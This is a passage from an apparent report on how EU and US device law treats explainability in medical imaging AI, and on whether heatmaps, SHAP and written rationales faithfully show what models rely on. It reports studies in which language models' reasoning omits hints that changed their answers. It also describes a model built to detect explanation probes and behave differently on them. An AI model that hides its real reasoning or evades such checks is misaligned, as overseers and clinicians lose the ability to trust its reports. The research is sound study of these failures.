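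The intended purpose also determines the risk class, which runs from I (lowest) through IIa and IIb to III. Rule 11 of the MDR puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions in class IIa, unless those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health (IIb) or death or irreversible harm (III). Untreated pneumonia can kill, so a literal reading might put the pneumonia software in class III. However, van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, expected most imaging software to end up in class IIa or IIb. Under the older directive, 32 of the 100 radiology products they surveyed were in class I, which manufacturers certify themselves, and 53 were in class IIa. Similar products sometimes had different classes.

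From class IIa upwards, a notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and examines technical documentation, though not necessarily for every product. In class IIa it examines the documentation of at least one device from each category, and in class IIb at least one from each narrower group of similar devices. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of member state representatives, and the EU's AI Board have published joint guidance on how the MDR and the AI Act fit together. This guidance, *MDCG 2025-6* (MDCG, 2025), confirms that the same sampling applies to high-risk AI. A chest X-ray product could therefore be on sale without any outside assessor having looked at its heatmap.

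Software that a hospital develops for its own use can avoid this assessment if it meets the conditions in Article 5(5) of the MDR. MDCG concludes that such software is not high-risk under the AI Act, because no notified body has to assess it.

### The three parts of a clinical evaluation

MDCG 2020-1, an earlier document from the same committee, explains how manufacturers should carry out the clinical evaluation of medical software. It divides the evidence into three parts.

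Valid clinical association means that the software's type of output is connected with the condition. For pneumonia on a chest X-ray, the manufacturer can cite textbooks and clinical guidelines. Software that predicted heart attacks from photographs of the retina would need more evidence, because that connection is less well established. This part of the evaluation doesn't cover how the software arrives at its output. A manufacturer selling the pneumonia network that probably exploited differences between Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays could still have cited decades of literature on lung opacities to support this part.

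Technical performance means that the software generates the intended output accurately and reliably from the input. The manufacturer might show that the same film always scores 83% and that films from different X-ray machines give comparable results. A test of the heatmap's faithfulness would fit best here, but only if the heatmap counts as an intended output, and the guidance sets no measure of faithfulness. A manufacturer could show that its code follows the Grad-CAM formula correctly, but the heatmap could still misrepresent what the network relied on.

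Clinical performance means that the output is clinically relevant for the intended patients and users. Suppose the manufacturer tests the software on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have pneumonia. The software correctly flags 88 of those 100 and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900. Its sensitivity is 88% and its specificity is 90%, but only 88 of its 178 alerts, about half, are correct. That last figure would be very useful to a radiologist deciding whether to believe an alert. The manufacturer can calculate all three figures without generating any heatmaps.

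The MDR generally requires a new clinical investigation only for implants and class III devices. Manufacturers of other devices can rely on existing data, including published data on an equivalent device, if the data are sufficient. So a class IIa product may reach the market based on its accuracy on stored images, without an experiment on how radiologists respond to it.

### Risk management, usability and surveillance

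Annex I of the MDR requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, including risks from errors in use. They must first try to make the design safe, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then rely on warnings and training. The MDCG suggests that manufacturers can treat human oversight as one of these risk controls.

This is potentially stricter than the automation bias clause in the AI Act, because a warning in the manual is only the last resort. But it depends on the manufacturer recognising over-reliance as a hazard. If its risk file lists only "software gives wrong result", with "radiologist reviews the film" as the safeguard, the manufacturer is assuming that the radiologist will catch the software's errors, which automation bias makes less likely.

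The risk file may also be the best way under current device law to get an explanation tested. ISO 14971, the standard manufacturers normally follow, requires them to verify that their risk controls work. If a manufacturer lists the heatmap as a control, on the grounds that it helps radiologists notice errors, it should have evidence that radiologists notice more errors with it. The manufacturer can avoid this requirement by listing the heatmap only as a convenience.

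Usability testing is narrower. The manufacturer typically asks a few intended users to carry out important tasks in a simulated setting while observers record mistakes. The test may show that radiologists can find the heatmap, switch it off and understand its colour scale. It could also include films that the software gets wrong, but fifteen radiologists doing a few tasks each would give only a rough estimate of how often a heatmap leads people to accept a false result.

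After the product goes on sale, the manufacturer must collect data on its performance and report serious incidents. The MDR's definition of an incident includes "any inadequacy in the information supplied by the manufacturer", which could plausibly cover a misleading heatmap. But somebody has to notice that the heatmap was misleading before it can be reported. If a radiologist accepts a wrong "no pneumonia" result and the patient returns a week later with sepsis, the hospital will probably record a missed diagnosis. Nobody is likely to ask what the heatmap looked like, and the hospital may not have kept it.

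### How the FDA assesses radiology software

Much of the available evidence about products comes from the United States. According to *Closing the trust gap in medical imaging AI*, radiology accounts for 77% of the AI devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared.

Most of these devices reach the market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one, the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Of the 100 European products that van Leeuwen and colleagues surveyed, 51 also had US authorisation, 48 of them through 510(k). An untested feature can pass from one generation of devices to the next this way. If the predicate displayed a heatmap that nobody had tested for faithfulness,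 a similar heatmap in the new product is unlikely to be seen as raising a different question of safety or effectiveness.

The evidence the FDA expects depends on what the software does. Triage software flags urgent scans so a radiologist reads them sooner, and the main study is a standalone test that compares the flags with the true diagnoses. Detection software marks suspicious places on the image, and diagnostic software helps characterise what is there. For both, the FDA generally also wants evidence that readers do better with the software than without it.

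This evidence usually comes from a multi-reader, multi-case study, in which several radiologists interpret the same set of images under both conditions. They often read each image twice, some weeks apart so that they don't remember it. Having many readers matters because a product that helps one weak reader may not help the rest.

A reader study shows how people and software perform together, but it normally compares the complete product with no product, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation. Suppose radiologists correctly read 160 of 200 films alone and 169 with pneumonia software that displays a score and a heatmap. The score might account for the whole improvement, and the heatmap might even have made it smaller. To find out, the manufacturer would need a third condition in which radiologists saw the score without the heatmap.

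The other limitation is that an average can hide automation bias. Suppose the software is wrong on 20 of the 200 films:

| | Software right (180 films) | Software wrong (20 films) | All 200 films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 145 correct | 15 correct | 160 correct |
| Radiologists with the software | 160 correct | 9 correct | 169 correct |

The radiologists' accuracy fell from 75% to 45% on the films where they most needed to overrule the software, even though the study was a success and patients on the whole were better off. A regulator who sees only the overall results cannot tell whether the radiologists' oversight worked.

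### The FDA's guidance on transparency

The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts have published joint transparency principles for medical devices that use machine learning. They define transparency as how clearly appropriate information about a device reaches the people who need it, including its intended use, development, performance and, "when available, logic". The words "when available" make the last item conditional, much as "where applicable" does in Article 13 of the AI Act. The principles also build on an earlier one, that developers should focus on how well people and AI perform as a team, which a reader study can measure directly.

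FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance announced in January, gives more detailed recommendations. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) says the draft treats transparency and explainability as important in demonstrating safety and effectiveness. The agency wants people besides end users to understand the device's architecture and logic. According to Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient*, the draft has separate appendices on transparency design, performance validation and usability evaluation, and an example of a model card, a short standardised summary of a model.

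Separate appendices cover transparency and performance validation, which matters for explanations. A heatmap falls under transparency because it is part of what the user sees, while performance validation mainly concerns the device's results. An FDA reviewer could ask for evidence that users understand the heatmap, and a manufacturer could supply it without showing that the heatmap is faithful to the model.

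The guidance is still a draft. In fiscal year 2026, the FDA put the final version on its B-list of documents to publish if resources permitted. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has now made finishing it a top priority for fiscal year 2027, along with a draft on generative AI. Even the final guidance would consist of nonbinding recommendations for manufacturers.

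### Explainability as a way out of device regulation

In the US, explainability also helps determine whether some software is a medical device at all. The 21st Century Cures Act excludes certain decision support software from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from earlier that month, sets out its interpretation of the four conditions. The software must:

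1. not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an ECG machine;
2. display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or clinical guidelines;
3. support or provide recommendations to a health professional, rather than replace or direct that person's judgement;
4. enable the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

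The first condition rules out the pneumonia software, however good its explanations are. In one FDA example, software takes the findings a radiologist has already written after reading an image and drafts a summary with a recommended diagnosis based on guidelines. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against that software. If the same software also analyses the image to produce the findings, it is a device that the agency will oversee.

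The fourth condition is the closest US law comes to requiring software to be explainable. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the inputs, the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. It also recommends that the output include relevant information about the individual patient, such as missing or unexpected values. The agency adds that clinicians benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to that patient, for example by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline.

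A heatmap would provide little of the recommended information. That information is closer to what a careful doctor wants to know about a blood test, and it would also be useful for the pneumonia software.

The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It connects this with automation bias, which it expects to increase when people have to act urgently. National Law Review points out that the agency used to treat urgency mainly under the third condition. Under the 2026 version, the question is mostly whether the clinician has time to check, which seems better because an explanation is no use to someone who has no time to read it.

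The ward doctor's sepsis score fails the first condition if the software analyses a continuous stream of heart-rate readings. If it uses only measurements that a nurse takes once per shift, it may pass that condition, but it probably fails the fourth because sepsis is an emergency. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, if it otherwise meets the conditions. The same software becomes a focus of oversight if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

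Regulating software less when a clinician can check it makes some sense, but it creates an awkward incentive. A developer whose explanations appear good enough can avoid clearance, along with the standalone tests and reader studies that might have exposed a faulty explanation. The FDA says only that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases to show that they meet the fourth condition. A developer might attach a list of Shapley values to a complicated risk model and claim that clinicians can now review its basis. If the list misrepresents the model, clinicians can't review its basis, and the software arguably fails the condition. But developers don't have to submit exempt software to the FDA, so the agency would probably find out only after a complaint.

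EU law has no equivalent exemption. Software intended to inform the diagnosis of an individual patient is normally a device even if a doctor can check every step.

### What authorised products contain

Between January 2016 and October 2023, the FDA cleared 104 AI products that help clinicians interpret medical images, not counting updated versions separately. Triage products made up 59% of them and detection products 19%. Triage products do not mark the location of a finding, so products most often gave no explanation. Those that did usually showed a location, such as a box or a heatmap. Five products described a finding in words, such as "round", five gave measurements, one showed similar cases, and none used counterfactual explanations.

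So the typical AI product for reading scans in the US at that time gave little or no post-hoc explanation, and whether marked locations count as explanations depends partly on the definition. When detection software draws a box around a suspected tumour, the box is the result, and the manufacturer has to show that the software finds tumours. A heatmap beside a pneumonia score can look much the same on the screen but may have no comparable evidence behind it. Testing whether a location is correct also doesn't show whether it reflects what the network used, because a box can surround a real tumour even if the network found it partly from something elsewhere in the image.

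Evidence for European products is harder to obtain. Manufacturers give their clinical evidence to the notified body, but the files are not public (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence in radiology*). The peer-reviewed literature is often all that a hospital can consult.

van Leeuwen and colleagues searched this literature for the 100 CE-marked radiology products they had identified in 2020, and found nothing for 64 of them. They sorted the papers on the other 36 into six levels. Level 1 covers technical feasibility and level 2 the accuracy of the software alone. At level 3, researchers examine whether the software improves or changes radiologists' diagnoses. Levels 4 to 6 cover treatment decisions, patients' health and costs. Only 18 products had evidence at level 3 or above.

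Antonissen and colleagues repeated the survey with 173 products on the market in March 2023:

| | 100 products in 2020 | 173 products in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| No peer-reviewed evidence | 64% | 34% |
| Evidence at levels 1 and 2 only | 18% | 35% |
| Evidence at level 3 or above | 18% | 31% |

This is a real improvement, and some of it comes from products having been around for longer. Among the 85 products in both surveys, the share without evidence fell from 61% to 19%. The quality of the studies improved less. Of the papers added in the second survey, 45% were independent of the manufacturer and 16% were prospective, both slightly lower than before. Antonissen and colleagues mention two large studies of breast screening, MASAI and PRAIM, which appeared too late for their survey, but they find that such evidence is still rare outside breast imaging.

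Manufacturers may keep their studies confidential, so a missing paper does not prove that the notified body saw no evidence. The surveys also measure whether products work, not whether their explanations do. Level 3 is the most relevant to oversight because it includes reader studies, but a product can reach it with a study that never tests the explanation separately from the rest of the product. About seven in ten products had no published evidence even at that level.

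### Does device law already cover what the AI Act requires?

The table compares the duties in the AI Act with the closest requirements for devices.

| AI Act duty, and who has it | Closest EU device requirement and usual evidence | Closest US practice | Does anyone have to test the explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output that the hospital can interpret (Article 13, manufacturer) | Instructions for use; usability testing | Labelling; a model card under the 2025 draft | Users may have to understand it, but nobody has to show that it is faithful |
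| Awareness of automation bias (Article 14, manufacturer) | Risk file, if it lists over-reliance as a hazard | Reader study for some software, usually reporting overall accuracy | In the EU, if the manufacturer relies on it as a risk control |
| Ability to overrule the output (Article 14, manufacturer) | Safe design; usability testing | Labelling; usability testing | No |
| Declared accuracy (Article 15, manufacturer) | Clinical evaluation, often with stored images | Standalone test; reader study for some software | Only if it counts as a result, such as a mark on a tumour |
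| Competent overseers and monitoring (Article 26, hospital) | Training information and surveillance by the manufacturer | Hospitals report deaths and serious injuries | No |

Industry organisations argue that the MDR already covers this. The argument matters because, under Article 2(13) of the AI Act, the Commission can limit a requirement only where device law protects people at least as well.

The manufacturers have a good case on accuracy. A clinical evaluation must link the software's output to a medical condition and to the intended patients, which is more demanding than declaring an accuracy figure in the instructions. Much of Article 13 also overlaps with the information manufacturers must already supply under the MDR.

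It is harder to tell whether the MDR covers human oversight. A Commission official told the European Parliament that it does not. MDCG takes a more mixed view. It states that the MDR does not explicitly address risks specific to AI, and that the AI Act adds a requirement to validate transparency and human oversight. But the same sentence lists accuracy and cybersecurity among the additions, and device law plainly covers both to some extent, so the list does not settle whether the MDR covers human oversight. Elsewhere, MDCG says human oversight could count as a risk management measure, which is close to what the industry argues.

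Whether the MDR is equivalent on automation bias therefore depends on how notified bodies apply it. The MDR does not prevent them from requiring manufacturers to list over-reliance as a hazard and show that their design reduces it. If they did, device law would protect patients better than a clause about awareness. But Annex I does not mention automation bias, and a manufacturer can argue that a radiologist who understood "pneumonia, 83%" and agreed with it made no error in using the device. Article 14 gives the notified body a provision that explicitly mentions automation bias.

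The equivalence argument is weakest for hospitals. The MDR mainly regulates manufacturers, and it does not require a radiology department to assign competent people to oversee its software or to support them in doing so. This gap would matter if the bill to move devices to Section B became law.

MDCG goes furthest on explanations, reading the two laws together as making transparency and explainability "binding obligations". It writes that manufacturers must provide interpretation tools that make AI outputs "meaningful and trustworthy". This is stronger than the wording of Article 14, and the guidance has no legal force. It also does not specify how a manufacturer should show that an interpretation tool is accurate. The two laws are equivalent on that point, because neither sets a test of faithfulness. Removing medical devices from Articles 13 to 15 would not abolish any existing test of heatmaps,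 but a notified body that wanted one could then rely only on the MDR's general safety requirements.

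## Do explanation methods show what the model relied on?

No law sets a test of faithfulness, but researchers have devised several. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tried eight heatmap methods on chest X-rays, and every method failed at least one of their tests. Most tests measure something easier to observe than faithfulness, so the meaning of a failure depends on the test.

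### Scrambling the network

A heatmap that reflects what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the weight test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and drew a new map after each step. In the label test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 7 might be labelled "2", until it had memorised more than 95% of them. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

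Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed both tests. Plain gradients colour each pixel according to how much a small change in it would alter the score. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of plain gradients that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. In the weight test, the maps from these two methods hardly changed, even when all the network's weights were random.

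These maps can still look excellent. Adebayo and colleagues compared them with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without a trained model, and found the two strikingly similar. On an X-ray, such a map would trace the ribs, the heart and the border of any opacity, whether or not the network could recognise pneumonia. Arun and colleagues mention a study in which ophthalmologists and optometrists rated Guided Backpropagation highly.

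Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients as the image fades in from a blank one. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network had been randomized, but the pattern of which pixels counted for and against the label no longer correlated with the original. Someone who looked only at the bright areas could easily miss the difference.

Failing the test can rule a method out, but passing it doesn't show that the method is faithful. A procedure that converted the weights into meaningless speckle would also pass, because it would produce a new map whenever the weights changed.

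Whether a method fails depends on how researchers measure similarity. Adebayo and colleagues used several measures. On one, the structural similarity index (SSIM), Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the result also depends on how the random weights are chosen.

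The result of a sanity check also depends on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network, so Guided Backpropagation passed the check on these images.

Newer methods tend to pass the randomisation test. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) introduced a method whose maps became much less similar to the originals as the researchers randomised more layers of a network trained on everyday photographs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that the maps of a transformer, a more recent type of network, also changed greatly under the test, and concluded that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". That conclusion is too strong,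 because the test shows only that the maps depend on the network's weights.

### Finding the disease on chest X-rays

Arun and colleagues used 10,675 X-rays for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and 14,863 for pneumonia. They first tested localisation, checking whether the brightest parts of each map fell inside the areas that radiologists had already marked as diseased. Their measure, on which a perfect map scores 1, combines precision, the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside a mark, with recall, the share of marked pixels that the map highlights.

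They also made a map that was the same for every patient. It was the average of all the radiologists' marks in the training and validation images, so it highlighted the places where the disease usually appears.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap method (Smooth Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of other patients' marks | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
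| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI located disease better than the average map, an overlay that was the same for every patient. Grad-CAM did worse than the average map for pneumonia and was not significantly different from it for pneumothorax. Arun and colleagues recommend that manufacturers who want to show radiologists where the disease is use a network trained to locate it.

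To pass the weight test, a method's map from the random network had to differ from its map from the original network at least as much as maps of two different patients differ from each other. Five of the eight methods failed on the pneumothorax images and two on the pneumonia images. Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation passed on both, although Adebayo and colleagues had found that Guided Backpropagation failed with photographs. XRAI failed on both, although it was the best at finding the disease. XRAI divides the image into regions along visible boundaries and scores each region, so the anatomy, rather than the network, is probably part of the reason its maps look good.

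The researchers also tested repeatability by training the same network twice from different random starting points and comparing the maps for the same X-ray. They tested reproducibility by comparing maps from networks of two different designs. They measured similarity with SSIM, on which identical maps score 1. For pneumonia, XRAI scored 0.836 on repeatability and 0.754 on reproducibility. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored 0.270 and 0.184.

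A low score here doesn't prove that the maps are unfaithful, because two networks can reach the same diagnosis from different parts of an image. But it still matters to the radiologist. After a software update, the same film might still score 83% but have its red patch somewhere else, and the radiologist would not know whether the network now relied on a different part of the image or only the map had changed.

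### Comparison with radiologists' outlines

A low localisation score is hard to interpret without knowing how well people do. In a later comparison, two radiologists outlined ten findings on X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection, and their outlines served as the correct answer. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings as a human benchmark. The researchers then tested seven heatmap methods against both.

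They measured overlap as intersection over union. If $H$ is the highlighted area and $R$ the radiologists' outline, the score is

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|H\cap R|}{|H\cup R|}$$

Suppose the outline covers 4 squares of a grid, the heatmap covers 9, and they share 3. Together they cover 10 squares, so the score is 0.3. The researchers also used a more lenient measure, the hit rate, which is how often the heatmap's brightest point falls inside the outline.

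Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its average overlap was still 24% below the human benchmark and its hit rate was 29% below. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76% for overlap and 66% for hit rate. Findings that were small or had complicated shapes were the hardest, as one would expect from Grad-CAM's coarse grid. A round nodule two centimetres across has an area of about 3 square centimetres, while one grid cell covers about 25, so a patch that filled the right cell exactly would have an overlap score of only about 0.13.

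But Grad-CAM beat the radiologists' benchmark on overlap for two findings, atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). Both are often large and have vague borders, so the three radiologists may have drawn them differently from the other two. Pneumonia was not among the ten findings, because it is a clinical diagnosis that an X-ray alone can't establish.

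High accuracy does not guarantee that a heatmap will highlight the finding the network detected. The network detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, very well, with an area under the curve of 0.969, but the brightest point of the heatmap fell on the device in only 36% of cases. The overlap score cannot show whether the network recognised these patients from something else in the image or used the device and the heatmap failed to show it.

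The maps tended to be better when the network was more confident, but the correlation was weak (0.285 across all findings). A score of 83% is therefore only a slight reason to trust the red patch.

### When two explanations differ

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 21 said they had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same output.

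Krishna and colleagues developed measures based on these complaints. Suppose one method lists a patient's three most important features, in order, as low oxygen, fever and age, and another lists them as fever, low oxygen and heart rate. The lists share two of three features, so their feature agreement is 0.67. No feature has the same position in both, so their rank agreement is 0.

For a network that classified news articles, rank agreement between most pairs of explanation methods was below 0.1. For a simpler network with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement tended to grow with the number of features and the complexity of the model, which is a concern for medical imaging, where models are complex and take many inputs.

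For photographs, agreement between methods varied widely. LIME and a version of SHAP, which both worked with patches of the image, produced rankings with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which worked with single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. But LIME and SHAP both hide parts of the image and measure how the output changes, so they could agree because they make the same mistakes. Integrated Gradients compares the image with a blank one, while SmoothGrad looks at the effect of small changes to the image, so they can differ without either being wrong.

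In practice, users don't know which explanation answers their question. When Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. A product normally shows only one explanation, so a radiologist wouldn't see the conflict.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This might make models easier to explain, but agreement that a developer has trained for is poor evidence that the explanations are right.

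### Small changes and deliberate manipulation

Explanations can also differ between two nearly identical images, though some methods are much steadier than others. On a scale from 1 to 5, Sovrano and colleagues gave SHAP 4 for stability and LIME 1. LIME picks its patches at random, so it can even give different explanations of the same image on two runs. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) describes instability between nearly identical images as an unavoidable result of approximating a complicated model with a simple one, which seems too strong given how much the methods differ.

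Other researchers have changed explanations on purpose. In one kind of attack, they alter an image too slightly for people to see, which moves the heatmap but leaves the model's output the same. This matters less in a hospital, where few people have a reason to tamper with a heatmap, but it shows that a heatmap can move a long way when the image has barely changed.

Another attack hides what a model uses. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial inputs, many of which don't resemble any real patient, so a developer can build a model that detects such inputs and behaves differently on them. For example, the model might base every real patient's risk score on their type of insurance but use temperature when the input looks artificial. The explanation would then list temperature and leave out insurance. Most manufacturers don't want to do this, but a model built without intent to deceive may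 also behave oddly on inputs unlike its training data, and the explanation will mix that behaviour with its behaviour on real patients.

### What a list of contributions cannot tell

A ward doctor who sees "temperature: +30 points" beside a risk score will probably assume that the score would fall if the fever came down. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this kind of inference can be no better than guessing.

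Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this patient and its average output for a set of reference patients. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature gets the contribution it would get if its effect were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM, whose values don't add up to the model's output, or LIME.

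Take two models that estimate risk from temperature alone, and use one healthy person at 37 °C as the reference.

| Temperature | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 37.0 °C (reference) | 10% | 10% |
| 38.5 °C | 35% | 45% |
| 39.0 °C (the patient) | 40% | 40% |
| 39.5 °C | 45% | 35% |

With only one feature, completeness fixes its contribution at 40 − 10 = 30 points in both models. The explanation is therefore "+30" for both, even though a half-degree drop in the patient's temperature would lower the risk score in model A and raise it in model B.

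Now suppose the doctor sees "+30" and concludes with probability $p$ that the score rises with temperature. The doctor is right about model A with probability $p$ and right about model B with probability $1-p$. These always add up to 1, which is also what a coin toss achieves. A doctor who always trusts the plus sign is right about every model like A and wrong about every model like B. In the language of diagnostic tests,

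$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

when each is measured on the least favourable model.

In this example, the contribution depends on the model's output at 37 °C, while the doctor's question is about its behaviour near 39 °C. If model B gave 45% at 37 °C instead of 10%, the contribution would change from +30 to −5, even though the model's behaviour near 39 °C had not changed. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that for any behaviour near the patient and any contribution, some model has both. This holds for types of model flexible enough for their output to bend in a few places, including ordinary neural networks.

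The theorem concerns the worst case, and a network trained on real patients may never look like model B. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues studied a family of very simple curves with one random coefficient, and found that the sign of the contribution gave the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained networks on five tables of data and three sets of small images. In almost all of these experiments, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to the level of guessing, both in identifying the direction of an effect and in detecting whether a feature mattered at all. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did much better than guessing on the images.

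These experiments are good evidence against reading a SHAP value as a prediction of what would happen if the feature changed. They are less informative about heatmaps in radiology, because none of the images were medical and the researchers asked about single pixels, whereas a radiologist wants to know about a region.

Sovrano and colleagues gave exact SHAP values 5 out of 5 for including the features that matter and leaving out those that don't. They rated methods by reviewing the literature, starting from ChatGPT estimates that they revised, and their scores only rank the methods against each other. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because SHAP can correctly divide up the difference from the reference patients and still be useless for predicting what a change in temperature would do.

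*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that a separate contribution for each feature can't represent even some very simple models with one group of correlated features, but that contributions for whole groups can. In the earlier example of fever and low oxygen, a group explanation could assign the 20 points that appear only when both signs are present to the pair, rather than dividing them between the two signs.

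Despite the theorem, all of these methods describe linear models correctly, and gradients give the right answer for sufficiently small changes. Anyone who can run the model repeatedly can also vary the temperature and see how the output changes.

Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many runs this takes. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and somebody wants to know whether changing one feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. With $n$ random changes, the chance of detecting such an effect is at least

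$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\times 0.01}{0.05}\right)^n = 1-0.6^n$$

Five runs give 92%. Testing ten pixels that might form a watermark takes roughly 20,000 runs, because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels. A manufacturer could easily do this in a laboratory for one suspected watermark, but nobody could do it for every possible group of pixels.

### Finding shortcuts

The best-known success for heatmaps in radiology came early in the pandemic, when many teams published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) showed that such networks relied on confounding factors rather than signs of disease. The positive and negative training images often came from different hospitals, so a network could succeed by telling the hospitals apart.

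According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, researchers built a network typical of dozens of published ones, made hundreds of variants, and tested them on thousands of X-rays. They looked for shortcuts only after performance fell on images from new sources. Heatmaps highlighted text markers and other features at the edges of the images. The researchers then swapped markers between X-rays and checked whether the output changed. This test gives stronger evidence of what the model relied on than the heatmaps alone.

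The heatmaps were useful, but the first warning came from testing the model on data from new hospitals. The researchers also knew what to look for, and they could recognize it in the heatmaps because a marker in the corner of an image is obviously not a sign of pneumonia.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined the harder case in which the user does not know what the shortcut is. They added artificial signals to training images to produce networks that demonstrably relied on those signals, and tested heatmaps, concept-based explanations and lists of influential training images. These methods were ineffective at revealing an unknown shortcut, especially one that people can't easily see, such as a slight blur. Heatmaps could also suggest that a network relied on a shortcut when it did not.

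This limitation is serious for X-rays because the traces of image processing that Zech and colleagues suspected resemble a blur much more than a metal token.

### Written rationales

A language model can explain its answer about an X-ray in a paragraph that sounds like a radiologist's report. Because these explanations are text rather than highlighted pixels, researchers test them by changing the input and comparing the new answer with the new explanation.

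Suppose a model that reads images and text is given a chest X-ray and answers "no pneumonia". A tester repeats the request with one added sentence, "the referring doctor is fairly sure it is pneumonia", and the answer changes to "pneumonia". If the model's explanation mentions only an opacity in the right lower lobe, it has left out what changed the answer. Over many such cases, the tester can calculate how often the explanation mentions the hint's influence. The tester can also change the evidence, for instance by replacing the X-ray with a normal one. If the model still describes the opacity, the description did not come from the image.

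In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton and colleagues (2025) applied the second idea to written medical questions. They changed or removed individual facts about a patient, measured how much each fact affected the answer, and compared these effects with the facts the explanations presented as important. Some explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer.

Jin and colleagues (2024) examined whether a model's explanations of medical images were correct, which is a different question from whether they were faithful. They gave GPT-4V, an early model that could read images, diagnostic picture quizzes from a medical journal. It chose the right answer more often than the doctors in the study did, but 35.5% of its correct answers came with a flawed explanation, most often because it had misdescribed the image. In those cases, the model either reached the diagnosis some other way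 or relied on the flawed explanation and was right by chance.

The clearest figures on hints come from outside medicine. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions. When the models used a hint, the reasoning they wrote before answering mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer, on average, than reasoning that mentioned it, so detail is not a sign that an explanation is faithful. Newer models have replaced both, and the percentages may not apply to them.

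If an explanation leaves out a hint that changed the answer, these tests show that it is incomplete in an important way. But if it mentions the hint, they can't show whether the rest of the explanation is correct, because the tester knows only about the part of the input that changed.

### The missing answer key

Researchers usually don't know what the network relied on, and all of these tests work around that problem. Radiologists' outlines can't show this either. A heatmap that faithfully highlighted the metal token would score zero for overlap with the outlines, so overlap measures plausibility.

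Developers can try to measure faithfulness directly by covering the highlighted area and running the network again. If the score for pneumonia drops from 83% to 30% when they cover the highlighted area, but only to 78% when they cover another area of the same size, the map seems to have highlighted something important. But the network was probably never trained on X-rays with grey squares, so the square itself may have caused part of the drop. Covering the area with black, a blur or the average brightness can give different results.

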